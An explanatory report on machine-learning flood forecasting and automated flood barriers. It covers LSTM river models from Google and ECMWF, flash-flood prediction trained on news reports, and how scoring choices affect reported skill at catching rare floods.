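# Machine learning in flood forecasting and automated flood defence: reliability, failure and accountability

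## The steps from rainfall to a closed gate

Flood forecasting estimates how high a river or the sea will rise, where, and how soon. In automated flood defence, computers shut gates, start pumps or open valves in response to a forecast or a measured water level, with little or no help from a person. A machine learning program gets its internal numbers by fitting past data instead of from equations that an engineer wrote down. Such programs now do a good deal of the forecasting and much less of the gate control. Several steps connect the rain gauge to the gate, and a failure at any one of them can be enough to flood a town.

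### One storm, link by link

On 21 October 2021 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, closed the Thames Barrier for the 200th time. The barrier is a row of ten steel gates across the river near Woolwich, downstream of central London. According to the agency's *Thames Barrier closed for 200th time*, low pressure and northerly winds had coincided with spring tides, the extra-high tides around new and full moon. The gates were due to start moving at about 10:45 and take around 90 minutes, ahead of high tide at about 14:30.

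A closure like this begins with measurement. According to the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*, weather satellites, oil rigs, weather ships and coastal stations report signs of a surge, and gauges send tide, river, pressure and wind readings to the control room every minute. On land, rain gauges measure rainfall at single points, radar estimates it over whole districts from the echoes of radio pulses, and satellites cover regions that have neither gauges nor radar. Streamgages, the measuring stations on rivers, record water level and flow.

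Measurements only cover rain that has fallen and wind that has blown. Later rain and wind have to come from a weather forecast, and errors in that forecast carry through to the flood forecast. If a storm passes fifty kilometres from its predicted track, the rain may fall in a different river basin.

The next step is to turn weather into water levels, which for a river means working out how much of the rain runs off and when it arrives. Dry ground absorbs much of the rain that would run straight off saturated ground into streams. Process-based models calculate this with equations for how water moves through the landscape. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run the computing behind two such systems, the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems, for over 15 years, according to its *AIFL* (2026). A machine-learning model instead learns the relation between weather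 and flow from past records. The one described in Google Research's *Our Models* takes in a year of past weather, seven days of forecast weather and fixed facts about the basin, such as its soils and land cover. It passes them through an LSTM, a neural network that keeps an internal memory as it processes a time series.

Forecasters predict sea level by adding the surge to the astronomical tide, which is predictable years ahead. The surge develops as wind pushes water against the coast and low air pressure lets the sea surface rise, by roughly a centimetre for each hectopascal the pressure falls.

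The forecast is then compared with a threshold for closing the gate. A storm surge barrier stands open in normal weather and closes to keep a storm-raised sea out of an estuary or bay. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) uses the term "closure decision level" for the forecast water level at which such a barrier must close. The Thames Barrier has no single closure decision level. Its operators use a mathematical matrix that combines the tide, the surge and the river flow over Teddington Weir, so the decision depends on both the river and sea forecasts. Of the barrier's 221 flood closures up to November 2025, 102 protected against flooding from the sea and the river combined.

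The forecast can trigger a public warning, a command to the machinery, or both. At the Thames Barrier, the Environment Agency can forecast dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead, and it closes the gates just after low tide, about four hours before the surge peaks. Closure then depends on steel, hydraulics and electrical power. Each main gate weighs 3,300 tonnes, and even an accurate forecast cannot keep the water out if a gate fails to move.

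### Measuring rivers and floods

Discharge, or streamflow, is the volume of water passing a point in a river per unit of time. A river 20 metres wide and 2 metres deep that flows at 1 metre per second has a discharge of 40 cubic metres per second. Google's model expresses discharge as a depth of water over the whole basin per day. For a basin of 1,000 square kilometres, 10 millimetres a day is about 116 cubic metres per second. People near a river care more about its height, which does not rise in proportion to discharge. In an example from USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a 54% increase in discharge on the Big Piney River in Missouri, from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, raises the water by only 2.25 feet.

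The return period is the average time between floods of at least a given size. The US Geological Survey (USGS) prefers yearly probability, because "100-year flood" suggests a timetable. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, whatever happened the year before. Over 30 years, the length of a common mortgage, the chance of at least one is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Floods come irregularly. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. The size of a 100-year flood is an estimate, usually from a record much shorter than a century. The two Big Piney discharges above are the ends of the 90% range for one such estimate.

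Lead time is how far ahead of an event a forecast is issued. A forecast issued at noon on Monday for a peak at noon on Wednesday has a lead time of 48 hours, and a nowcast has a lead time of zero. The lead time needed depends on the job. Ninety minutes would barely be enough to move the Thames gates, and deciding to move them takes additional time.

A basin counts as gauged if its measured flow was available for training the model, and as ungauged otherwise. Even a well-instrumented river is ungauged for a test if researchers held back its thirty years of records for testing. The difference in accuracy can be large. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's model over 1,223 basins. In gauged basins, the new version was about as reliable six days ahead as the old one was for the present day, while in ungauged basins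 the gain was one day.

### Scoring a forecast and a gate

Cohen and colleagues measured that gain with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), a score for a whole series of flows. It compares the forecast's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always predicts the observed mean:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observations and their mean)

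A perfect forecast has a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Suppose a river runs at 10, 20, 60 and 30 cubic metres per second on four days, and the forecast was 12, 25, 45 and 28. The squared errors add up to 258 and the squared differences from the mean flow of 30 add up to 1,400, so the NSE is 1 − 258/1,400, or about 0.82. If the river floods at 50, this forecast missed the flood despite its respectable score, because it predicted 45 on the day the flow reached 60.

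For that reason forecasters also count events. Suppose a river had 20 floods, and a model made 16 flood predictions, 12 of which were correct. Its precision, the share of predicted floods that happened, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of actual floods that it predicted, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example it is 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures than to the higher. A model that predicts only five of the 20 floods but raises no false alarms has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, and its F1 is 0.40.

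None of these scores measures the gate's reliability. Engineers measure that by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system does not work when needed. A barrier with a probability of 1 in 100 will on average fail to close once in every hundred requests. If storms require a closure once every ten years, that means an average of one failed closure in 1,000 years. With a probability of 1 in 10, the average would be one failed closure in 100 years.

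### Missing a flood and acting without one

A missed flood is a widely feared error. In January 2026, Storm Chandra flooded homes, businesses and roads in Dublin, which had received no rainfall warning, according to The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026). Forty millimetres of rain fell on the Phoenix Park in one day.

Acting when no flood comes does less harm each time than failing to act before a flood, but it still does harm. The Dutch government required that closures of the Maeslant Barrier, which guards the shipping route to Rotterdam, hinder ships as little as possible, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (1997). The designers had assumed the barrier would close at a forecast level of 3.20 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level close to mean sea level, which would shut the waterway about once in ten years at most. A needless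 closure can even add to the danger. *Optimisation of the Operation of the Ramspol Barrier*, a thesis on another Dutch barrier, points out that closing it blocks the outflow from inland, so water builds up on the side it should protect.

When forecasts are imperfect, lowering the threshold for closing a barrier means fewer missed floods but more unnecessary closures. Suppose the dikes behind a barrier fail at 4.0 metres and the forecast can be half a metre too low. Closing at a forecast of 3.5 metres guards against that error, but it also means closing for many storms that would have peaked below 4.0 metres. Barrier operators generally accept these extra closures. Mooyaart explains that they set the closure decision level below the critical level partly to allow for forecast errors. Some forecasting models tend toward the opposite error. AIFL, a learned river model from ECMWF, raised no false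 alarms in tests on floods with return periods of up to 50 years, but it missed some floods, especially the rarest. Whether that balance is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed flood would do, which a forecast score doesn't measure.

### Four degrees of automation

In the least automated systems, the software only advises a person. In November 2026 Dublin City Council began a winter pilot of a machine-learning warning model built on ten years of the council's flood-sensor data. In trials the model gave between 13 and 21 hours' notice. According to The Irish Times, experienced staff will review every alert, and they alone will decide whether to put up flood protection or warn the public. The Thames Barrier has a similar division of labour. In the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015), one of the barrier's forecasters describes how they watch the tides around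 the clock and brief a Duty Controller, who makes the decision.

With a forecaster in the loop, a person corrects doubtful inputs or adjusts the model's output before each forecast goes out. The California Nevada River Forecast Center works this way. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* describes this as the usual approach to real-time flood forecasting, and *A real-time evaluation and demonstration of strategies for ‘Over-The-Loop’ ensemble streamflow forecasting* (Wood, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reports that many, if not most, national systems for predicting streamflow use it.

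In over-the-loop forecasting, a forecaster watches an automated forecast and steps in only when needed. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) classifies the US National Water Model as an over-the-loop system. NCAR's *The OverTheLoop Streamflow Forecast Demonstration Project* notes that weather forecasting made the same change decades ago, with computers producing the forecast and forecasters interpreting it for the public.

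At the last degree of automation, the system acts without a person. The Maeslant Barrier closes by itself when the forecast water level exceeds 3.00 metres above NAP near Rotterdam or 2.90 metres near Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it. Mooyaart reports that the barrier's builders chose a fully automatic procedure to avoid human error. An operational team stands by whenever a flood threatens and can intervene by hand. Unlike the Thames Barrier, which stays open if nobody does anything, the Maeslant Barrier closes by default.

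### Learned models and written rules

How much a flood system does without people is separate from whether it uses machine learning. The Maeslant Barrier can close without an operator, but it follows thresholds that people chose and wrote down. Google's river model learned its parameters from data, but it doesn't operate any gates.

That pattern holds widely. Google runs its machine learning river model operationally on Flood Hub, its public warning site. In March 2026 Wittenberg (2026), in *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*, reported that the site was also using machine learning to issue flash flood forecasts in 150 countries. Storm surge barriers, by contrast, close under a strategy fixed in advance. Mooyaart finds that the main criterion is a forecast water level at every barrier except Ramspol, which uses measured levels. Machine learning is still rare in the steps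 between forecast and gate. White, Bertram and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of Artificial Intelligence for flood forecasting in Scotland*, searched the research literature and found 1,845 papers, 70% of them from 2020 or later. Most concerned ways to complement or replace the forecasting model. Few dealt with warnings and response, and the reviewers judged that the use of AI to issue warnings was still limited.

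So evidence that one kind of system is reliable does not show that the other is. An engineer can read a written rule and check what it does at every water level, so the failures to worry about are mostly outside the rule, such as a jammed valve, a software fault or a bad forecast. Nobody can check a learned model this way. Researchers have to test it on floods left out of its training data, and its accuracy there may not hold for a storm unlike any in that data. A high F1 score across a thousand rivers is therefore no evidence that a gate will close, and a barrier's long record of successful closures would not show that a learned controller could operate it reliably. An error in a learned model could still cause a failure at a barrier that uses a written closing rule. If operators fed the model's forecast into the rule, a forecast half a metre too low could leave the gates open even though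 the rule worked as its engineers intended.

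## How machine learning models forecast river floods and flash floods

The flow in a river today depends on months of past weather as well as on today's rain. Snow that fell in December may not reach the gauge until May. A forecasting model therefore needs to track how much water the basin already holds. Process-based models do this with named stores for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. An LSTM uses a list of numbers instead, and learns from past data how to update them.

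### Inside an LSTM

The network works through a weather record one day at a time. On day t it receives that day's inputs xₜ, such as rainfall, temperature and sunshine. It also carries over two lists of numbers from the previous day. The cell state cₜ₋₁ is its long-term memory, and the hidden state hₜ₋₁ is the part of that memory it released the day before. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, set out the daily update in six equations:

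- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- New information: gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- Hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Training adjusts the parameters W, U and b. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so each gate is a list of fractions, one for each memory cell. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of yesterday's memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new information is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory affects today's flow.

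Suppose one cell has come to represent stored snow and has a value of 2.0. On a freezing day with snowfall, the forget gate might be 0.99, the input gate 0.5 and the new information 0.6. The cell rises to 0.99 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.28. With the output gate at 0.05, the hidden value is only about 0.05, so the snow adds almost nothing to the predicted river flow. On a warm spring day, the forget gate might drop to 0.9, the input gate might drop to zero, and the output gate might rise to 0.8. The cell falls to 0.9 × 2.28 = 2.05 and the hidden value rises to 0.77, which the rest of the network can translate into meltwater.

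*Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020) explains that the forget gate controls how long the memory lasts. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 22% of a cell's content remains after 150 days, which would suit snow or groundwater. At 0.9, 12% remains after 20 days, which is closer to how wet topsoil behaves.

An output layer then turns the hidden state into a flow, in the simplest case with a weighted sum, y = w · hₜ + b. Because tanh keeps every hidden value between −1 and 1, this sum has a maximum, so the model can underestimate floods larger than any in the training data.

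In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network learns to use a memory cell for snow without being told to. They trained one small network, with ten memory cells, on a snowy basin and another on a basin without snow, and measured how many days of past weather affected each prediction. In the snowy basin, the number was less than 10 to 20 days in summer. It grew through the winter and levelled off at 140 to 150 days in early April, reaching back to about the start of the snow season. They also compared the memory cells with stores of snow, soil water and groundwater, and concluded that the network had learned patterns consistent with what hydrologists know. The dataset had no measurements of these stores, so they used estimates from a process-based model. Agreement with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with snow gauge measurements would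 have been.

To train a network, a program runs past weather through it, compares the predicted flow with the gauged flow, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. In older recurrent networks the correction shrank at each step back through time, so a snowfall in December could hardly influence what the network learned from a flood in May. The LSTM largely avoids this, because only the forget gate reduces the cell state as it passes from day to day. Very long sequences are still a problem. Half a year of hourly data is more than 4,300 steps, enough for even a forget gate close to 1 to erase most of the signal. The global models from Google and ECMWF predict daily flow, which keeps the sequences short but averages out peaks that last only a few hours.

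### One model for many rivers

Hydrologists usually get their best results by calibrating a model to one basin. Process-based models become considerably less accurate when they use one set of parameters for many basins. Kratzert and colleagues found that an LSTM avoids this loss of accuracy. They trained a single network on 531 US basins, using five daily weather variables and 27 fixed attributes of each basin. It outperformed both process-based models that shared parameters across basins and models that other research groups had calibrated to each basin separately.

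A plausible reason is that one river's record contains few large floods, while hundreds of records together contain many. Data from rivers that have had extreme storms can improve forecasts for a river with none on record. But pooling the records only helps if the network can distinguish between basins, since 50 millimetres of rain has a different effect on steep clay than on flat sand. This is the purpose of the fixed attributes, which include elevation, soil, forest cover and dryness.

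The simplest way to give the network a basin's attributes is to repeat them alongside the weather on every day of the sequence. Kratzert and colleagues also tried a variant that computes the input gate from the attributes alone, i = σ(W_i x_s + b_i), where x_s is the list of attributes. The gate then stays constant for each basin and determines which memory cells that basin uses. Similar basins can share cells, and researchers can inspect the gate to see which basins the network treats as similar.

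Maps and satellites provide such attributes almost everywhere, so a trained model can also make forecasts for rivers without gauges. Its accuracy there depends on whether the training data included rivers that behave similarly.

Pooling creates a problem in the error measure too. If training minimised ordinary squared error, large wet rivers would dominate, because their errors are bigger in absolute terms. Kratzert and colleagues therefore divided each squared error by a measure of how much that basin's flow normally varies:

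loss = average of (predicted − observed)² / (s + 0.1)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the basin's observed flow, and the 0.1 keeps the loss from becoming extremely large on rivers whose flow barely varies. ECMWF used almost the same formula for AIFL.

Most of the leading models also average the weather over the whole basin. A storm just above the gauge therefore produces the same input as an equally large storm in the distant headwaters, even though its water arrives sooner. ECMWF notes that this averaging also hides lakes, dams and the movement of water along the channel. Some newer designs divide the basin into connected units, but they need either more computing power or river maps more detailed than those available worldwide.

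### Google's version 2 model

Predicted weather has different errors from observed weather, so version 1 of Google's model used two LSTMs. The first processed the past year, and a small neural network converted its memory into the starting point for the second, which processed the coming week. Cohen and colleagues describe a fault in this handoff. The second LSTM sometimes started from a cell state outside its normal range, and its memory drifted back toward normal over the first few days of the forecast, which warnings often depend on. As a result, the predicted flow could jump at the start of the forecast without any change in the weather to explain it.

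Version 2 removes the handoff by running two stacked LSTMs, each with 512 memory cells, through the whole sequence of 365 past days and seven forecast days. The first processes the past weather and continues through the forecast week. The second receives the first's hidden state at every step, together with the forecast weather, and predicts the flow.

The model uses weather data from four sources: rainfall measured by rain gauges, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA); rainfall estimated from satellites, from NASA; a physics-based forecast from ECMWF; and forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. Only the last two provide forecasts, so the model has no NOAA or NASA data for the week it is predicting. Neither the fixed nor the daily inputs include the river's current level. The model is trained on river gauge readings, but it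 doesn't use new readings to correct its forecasts.

Version 2 can still forecast when one of its four input products is missing, for example because a satellite file is late, whereas a model that joined all four into one long list would stop. Each product has its own small network, called an embedding network, which converts the product and the basin's attributes into a list of 20 numbers in a common format. The model then averages the lists from whichever products are available. During training, Google also dropped inputs at random with a probability of 10%, so that the model learned to forecast without them.

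For each day, the model produces a probability distribution of flow, made up of several skewed curves. Cohen and colleagues scored only the mean of that distribution, so their results don't test whether the probabilities are accurate, for example whether floods that the model gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

They tested the model on about 1,220 basins, using data from 2016 to 2023. For each test year, they used a version trained without data from that year or the years on either side of it. The median scores were as follows.

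| Version 2 | Gauged, day 0 | Gauged, day 7 | Ungauged, day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GraphCast | NSE 0.83 | NSE 0.64 | NSE 0.48 |
| Without GraphCast | NSE 0.78 | NSE 0.50 | NSE 0.37 |

In the last column, version 1 also has a median NSE of 0.37 for ungauged basins at day 7, so the new design and extra training gauges together brought no improvement there. All of the gain came from better weather forecasts. This is surprising because the upgrade raised the number of training gauges from 5,680 to nearly 16,000, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, and the extra rivers would be expected to help most where local records are missing. The new design and data did help in gauged basins, but Google changed both at the same time, so the test cannot separate their effects.

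GraphCast improved the timing of the predicted rises and falls but reduced their size. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the training of AI weather models, which usually minimises squared error. If a model cannot determine whether heavy rain will fall in one place or thirty kilometres away, predicting moderate rain in both places gives the smallest expected squared error. The resulting forecast is more accurate on average but too smooth at the extremes, which is a problem for flood forecasting.

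The six-day gain in lead time in gauged basins rests on a statistical test that found no significant loss of accuracy between the old model's estimate for the present day and the new model's forecast six days ahead. The test could have missed a small loss, but probably not a large one, because it covered more than 1,200 basins.

The model was most accurate in wet, snowy and well-vegetated basins, where snow and soil smooth out the response to rain. It was least accurate in arid basins, where a river can rise suddenly and forecasts depend almost entirely on accurate rainfall data. Among ungauged basins, the improvement over version 1 was smaller where lakes and reservoirs covered more of the land. Dam operators decide when to release water, and those decisions are hard to predict from weather data alone.

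Both versions of Google's model scored well above two conventional global systems, GEOGLOWS and ECMWF's GloFAS. Google employees carried out the comparison, but ECMWF has since run its own test of version 1.

### Training on past weather, forecasting with predicted weather

ECMWF's AIFL has a simpler design. A single LSTM with 1,024 memory cells takes a 180-day window, the last ten days of which are the forecast period. It uses five weather variables from one source and 203 basin attributes, and it predicts one flow value per day, without probabilities. Extending the window to a year, the length Google uses, barely changed its accuracy.

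Researchers usually train river models on reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather that combines a weather model with decades of observations. A live system has to run on forecasts, which contain different errors. ECMWF calls this mismatch the reanalysis-to-forecast domain shift. A network trained on reanalysis may perform poorly if the forecasts it receives regularly overestimate rainfall on rainy days.

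ECMWF compared the distribution of daily rainfall in its reanalysis with that in its one-day forecasts at 2,003 basins. In the median basin, the two differed by only 4.5% of the average rainfall on a wet day. In the worst tenth of basins, the difference was more than 11.9%, and the largest was 63.8%. The largest differences were more common in Africa and South America than in Europe and North America.

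ECMWF trained AIFL in two stages. It first used reanalysis for 1980 to 2019 across 18,588 basins to teach the network how rain becomes flow. It then continued training on real one-day forecasts for 2016 to 2019 in the 2,010 basins with suitable records, making smaller adjustments to avoid overwriting what the network had already learned. Google's version 2 also uses both kinds of data, with reanalysis covering the years before its forecast archives begin, but combines them in one training run.

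ECMWF compared three ways of training the model to check whether the second stage helped. It scored them with the modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, average error and variability and equals 1 for a perfect result. The two-stage model had a median score of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a model trained only on forecasts and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of forecasts and reanalysis.

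These differences are modest, and the second stage, fine-tuning, slightly lowered the median. It helped most in basins where the earlier model had failed badly. The mean Kling–Gupta score rose from 0.21 to 0.44, although 23% of basins lost more than 0.1. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, the weather forecasts overestimated peak rainfall, and the model predicted too much flow until fine-tuning corrected it. ECMWF accepted small losses in many good basins to avoid very large errors in a few. This seems reasonable for a warning system, but it leaves towns in the basins that got worse with less accurate forecasts.

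In the final test, which covered 2021 to 2024, AIFL had a median NSE of 0.53. That figure overstates its skill as a ten-day forecast, because every day in the test used rainfall predicted only one day ahead. When ECMWF supplied rainfall from longer-range forecasts, the median NSE fell below zero beyond day five, so the observed mean would have been a better guess in the typical basin. The forecasts still got the average volume of water about right, but they got the timing of the flow wrong.

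ECMWF also compared AIFL with the published output of Google's version 1 at 1,218 shared stations. Google's median NSE was 0.62 and AIFL's was 0.52, although AIFL had the better Kling–Gupta score at 43% of the stations, and at 55% of those with basins under 1,000 square kilometres. ECMWF attributes Google's lead to combining several sources of rainfall data, whose errors partly cancel, and to training the model to predict a distribution, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. This explanation supports the part of Google's design that carried over into version 2. The comparison also shows that a fairly plain LSTM can achieve most of the accuracy of Google's model.

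### Learning flash floods from the news

River flood models are trained on data from river gauges, but many flash floods happen where there is no gauge nearby. Heavy rain on paved streets can overwhelm the drains within hours and flood an underpass far from any river. Cities including Barcelona and Manila have city-scale warning systems, but these depend on local sensors and calibration. Machine learning models also need records of past floods to train on.

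Google built such a record from news articles. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects articles about flooding in 80 languages and translates them into English. Gemini, Google's large language model, then separates reports of actual floods from warnings and policy stories. It także identifies when each flood happened, for example by using the publication date to interpret "last Tuesday", and the neighbourhood or street, which Google Maps converts into an area on a map. The pipeline has produced 2.6 million records from more than 150 countries since 2000. The largest comparable inventory, run by the United Nations and the European Commission, has about 10,000 entries.

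The two totals count different things. According to *google groundsource explorer*, an independent site for browsing the data, one large flood can appear as many records, one for each town or neighbourhood. The pipeline also discards areas larger than 5,000 square kilometres and events longer than seven days. In a manual check of 400 records, 60% had both the place and the date right, and 82% were close enough to be useful. The model was therefore trained on noisy data.

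The flash-flood model is also an LSTM. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* explains that the model uses seven days of past weather, a 24-hour forecast, and fixed attributes such as soils and land use. It then gives the probability of a flash flood within the next 24 hours in each 20-by-20-kilometre square. It covers only squares with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, and it does not predict floods from failed dams or levees.

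Each grid square covers 400 square kilometres, enough to contain a large city, while 82% of the flood records in the training data covered less than 50 square kilometres. A correct alert can warn a city to prepare but can't identify which streets will flood. The grid is coarse because it relies on weather data available worldwide, and many countries lack the radar that local systems use.

News coverage also distorts the record of where and when floods happen. Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *Groundsource*, acknowledge biases toward recent years, populated places and countries with more media coverage. BestHub's *How Google's Gemini Extracted 2.6 Million Flood Events from 150 Countries' News* reports that about 64% of the records date from 2020 to 2025 and links this to the growth of digital news. A trend in the raw counts would therefore mostly reflect changes in publishing rather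 than in flooding.

The forecasts could inherit the geographical bias. If no newspaper covered a flood, the data omit it, and the model may learn that similar weather is harmless in that place. Because the model also uses data on urbanisation and human activity, it could partly learn where people report floods instead of where floods occur. Restricting the model to populated areas reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a city of a million people may have little online news.

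The same gaps make the model hard to test. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, measured precision against Groundsource, so a correct alert for an unreported flood counted as a false alarm. They checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms had been real floods. They measured recall against the UN and European inventory, which concentrates on severe events. They left out countries with fewer than ten events in the inventory, including many in Africa, where a global model that needs no local sensors could be most useful.

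As a benchmark, Google scored the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings on the same grid and got a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. It reports that its own model performs similarly in many countries that often flood, including parts of South America and South-East Asia. This is encouraging for places with no warnings, but it does not show that the model could replace the American service, because Google had to convert the service's warnings to its own coarse squares and 24-hour windows before scoring them.

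### Who runs learned models now

Google is the largest operator of machine-learning flood forecasts. It began in 2018 with a pilot in India that used live river measurements. By August 2026 its forecasts covered 150 countries, where more than 2 billion people live, according to Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*. Version 2 supplies the river forecasts on Flood Hub, while Google still labels the site's urban flash-flood forecasts a beta. Google also shares the flash-flood data with emergency agencies, as beSpacific's *Google is using old news reports and AI to predict flash floods* notes. An agency that acts on these forecasts does not run the model itself, so it depends on Google for both the forecasts and any corrections to them.

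ECMWF is more cautious about using machine learning to forecast river flow than weather. It already runs a machine-learning weather model, AIFS, as a fully operational service. In August 2026, it said it was exploring how machine learning could complement the process-based models behind the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems. It designed its river-flow model, AIFL, to fit into its real-time forecasting, but has not announced that AIFL will replace either system.

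Dublin City Council's model is still at the pilot stage. For flash floods, the US National Weather Service and the World Meteorological Organization's guidance system still use mainly remote sensing and numerical weather models. Zlydenko and Cohen note that such systems rely on professional hydrologists to interpret the results.

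## How often the forecasts catch rare floods

A ten-year flood happens on average once in about 3,650 days. People need the warning for that one day, but the scores that Google and ECMWF quote most for their river models, such as the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), measure accuracy over all days. Event counts include only the floods, but their results depend heavily on what researchers accept as a hit.

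### How a high NSE can hide missed floods

The NSE squares each error, so it penalises a forecast only lightly for falling somewhat short of a peak. A forecast that reaches 85% of the peak has a squared error of about 2% of the square of the peak.

At Straimont in Belgium, a five-year flood starts at 55.1 cubic metres per second. During Storm Henk in January 2024, the river there peaked at 56.5. A day ahead, ECMWF's AIFL model had forecast 55.5, which counts as a hit. A forecast of 55.0 would have counted as a miss, although the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) would barely have changed. Event counts score such a near miss the same as a forecast of no flood at all, even though it might still have put a flood agency on alert.

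The NSE can also look high when researchers pool many rivers into one score. *Hapi* (Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network from Argonne National Laboratory that forecasts flow across the contiguous United States on a grid of roughly 5 kilometres. When the researchers calculated one NSE for all grid cells together, the model scored 0.997 a day ahead. Most of the variation in such a pool is between large rivers and small creeks, so a forecast earns most of its score by telling them apart. Repeating the last known flow for three days scored 0.970.

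Hapi's median NSE a day ahead, with each cell scored separately, was 0.90 against GloFAS's reconstruction of past flows, which Hapi was trained to reproduce. The median was 0.16 against measurements at 3,881 US river gauges.

Zhang and colleagues then multiplied Hapi's rainfall input by random factors to test how errors in the weather forecast might affect its predictions. Two days ahead, the strongest noise lowered the pooled NSE only from 0.990 to 0.987, but it lowered the F1 for 100-year floods from 0.269 to 0.039. The researchers did not match the noise to the errors of any real weather forecast, and the strongest setting also raised average rainfall by about 65%. The test therefore can't be used to predict how Hapi would perform in live use, but it shows that a model can have an excellent NSE and almost no skill at identifying rare floods.

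### Google's claim about extreme floods

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports how reliably version 1 of Google's river model predicted floods. Its authors included staff at ECMWF, which runs the GloFAS forecasts. The paper concluded that Google's forecasts up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the present day, and that the model predicted five-year floods at least about as well as GloFAS predicted one-year floods.

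The test used 5,680 gauges. Google split them into ten groups and trained the model ten times, each time leaving out one group for testing, along with the years under test. Every river was therefore tested as if it had no gauge. The test was easier for GloFAS, because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test rivers.

Four choices in the scoring later became the subject of dispute:

- **Thresholds.** Nearing and colleagues calculated the size of a ten-year flood twice for each river, once from the measured flows and once from the model's own simulated flows. They counted a hit when each series crossed its own threshold.
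- **Timing.** The two crossings could be up to two days apart in either direction.
- **Rarity.** The floods had return periods of one, two, five and ten years.
- **Benchmark.** The comparison was with GloFAS, and only with its nowcasts, because its archive of past forecasts did not yet cover a full year.

The scores were modest even under these rules. For five-year floods, the average F1 of Google's model ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, while that of GloFAS ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.46 means that the model misses more than half of the floods and more than half of its predictions are false. For ten-year floods, the model did better than GloFAS at 49% of gauges and at least as well at 76%. The paper supports the claim that the model was better than GloFAS, but it doesn't show that the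 model caught most floods.

### The 2026 recount

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) rescored the same model in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* Two of the eight authors work for the Canadian provincial agencies that forecast floods in Alberta and Manitoba. The study used Google's published code and model output for 5,065 basins, but applied the threshold from the measured flows to both measured and predicted flows, and required the predicted and actual floods to fall on the same day. For the rarest floods, it pooled events from all basins because a single river has too few to score.

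| Return period | Floods missed, original rules | Predictions that were false, original rules | Floods missed, strict rules | Predictions that were false, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

All these figures are for nowcasts, in which the model used estimates of rain that had already fallen. Forecasts several days ahead would therefore do worse.

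Li and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 93%, by which they mean the share of the model's flood predictions that were false. Statisticians usually use that term for the share of days without a flood on which the model raises an alarm, which here would be a small fraction of 1%.

Suppose 100 ten-year floods occur. Under the original rules, the model predicts 34 of them and misses 66. Those 34 hits are 32% of its predictions, so it makes about 106 predictions (34 / 0.32), about 72 of them false alarms. Under the strict rules, it predicts 6 of the floods and misses 94. Those 6 hits are 7% of its predictions, so it makes about 86 (6 / 0.07), about 80 of them false alarms.

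Both totals are close to 100. The original rules nearly guarantee this, because a model crosses its own ten-year level about once every ten years. Under the strict rules, which don't guarantee it, the model still predicted ten-year floods nearly as often as they happened. Its main error at this level was predicting them on the wrong day or river. Same-day scoring makes timing errors look especially bad, because a forecast one day late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

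For 100-year floods, by contrast, catching 6 floods in 100 with a precision of 1% implies about 600 predictions for every 100 real floods, or between 400 and 1,200 allowing for rounding. Pooling may explain part of this. If the model's predictions for a river are always too high, they will repeatedly cross the measured 100-year level, and a modest number of such rivers could produce most of the false alarms.

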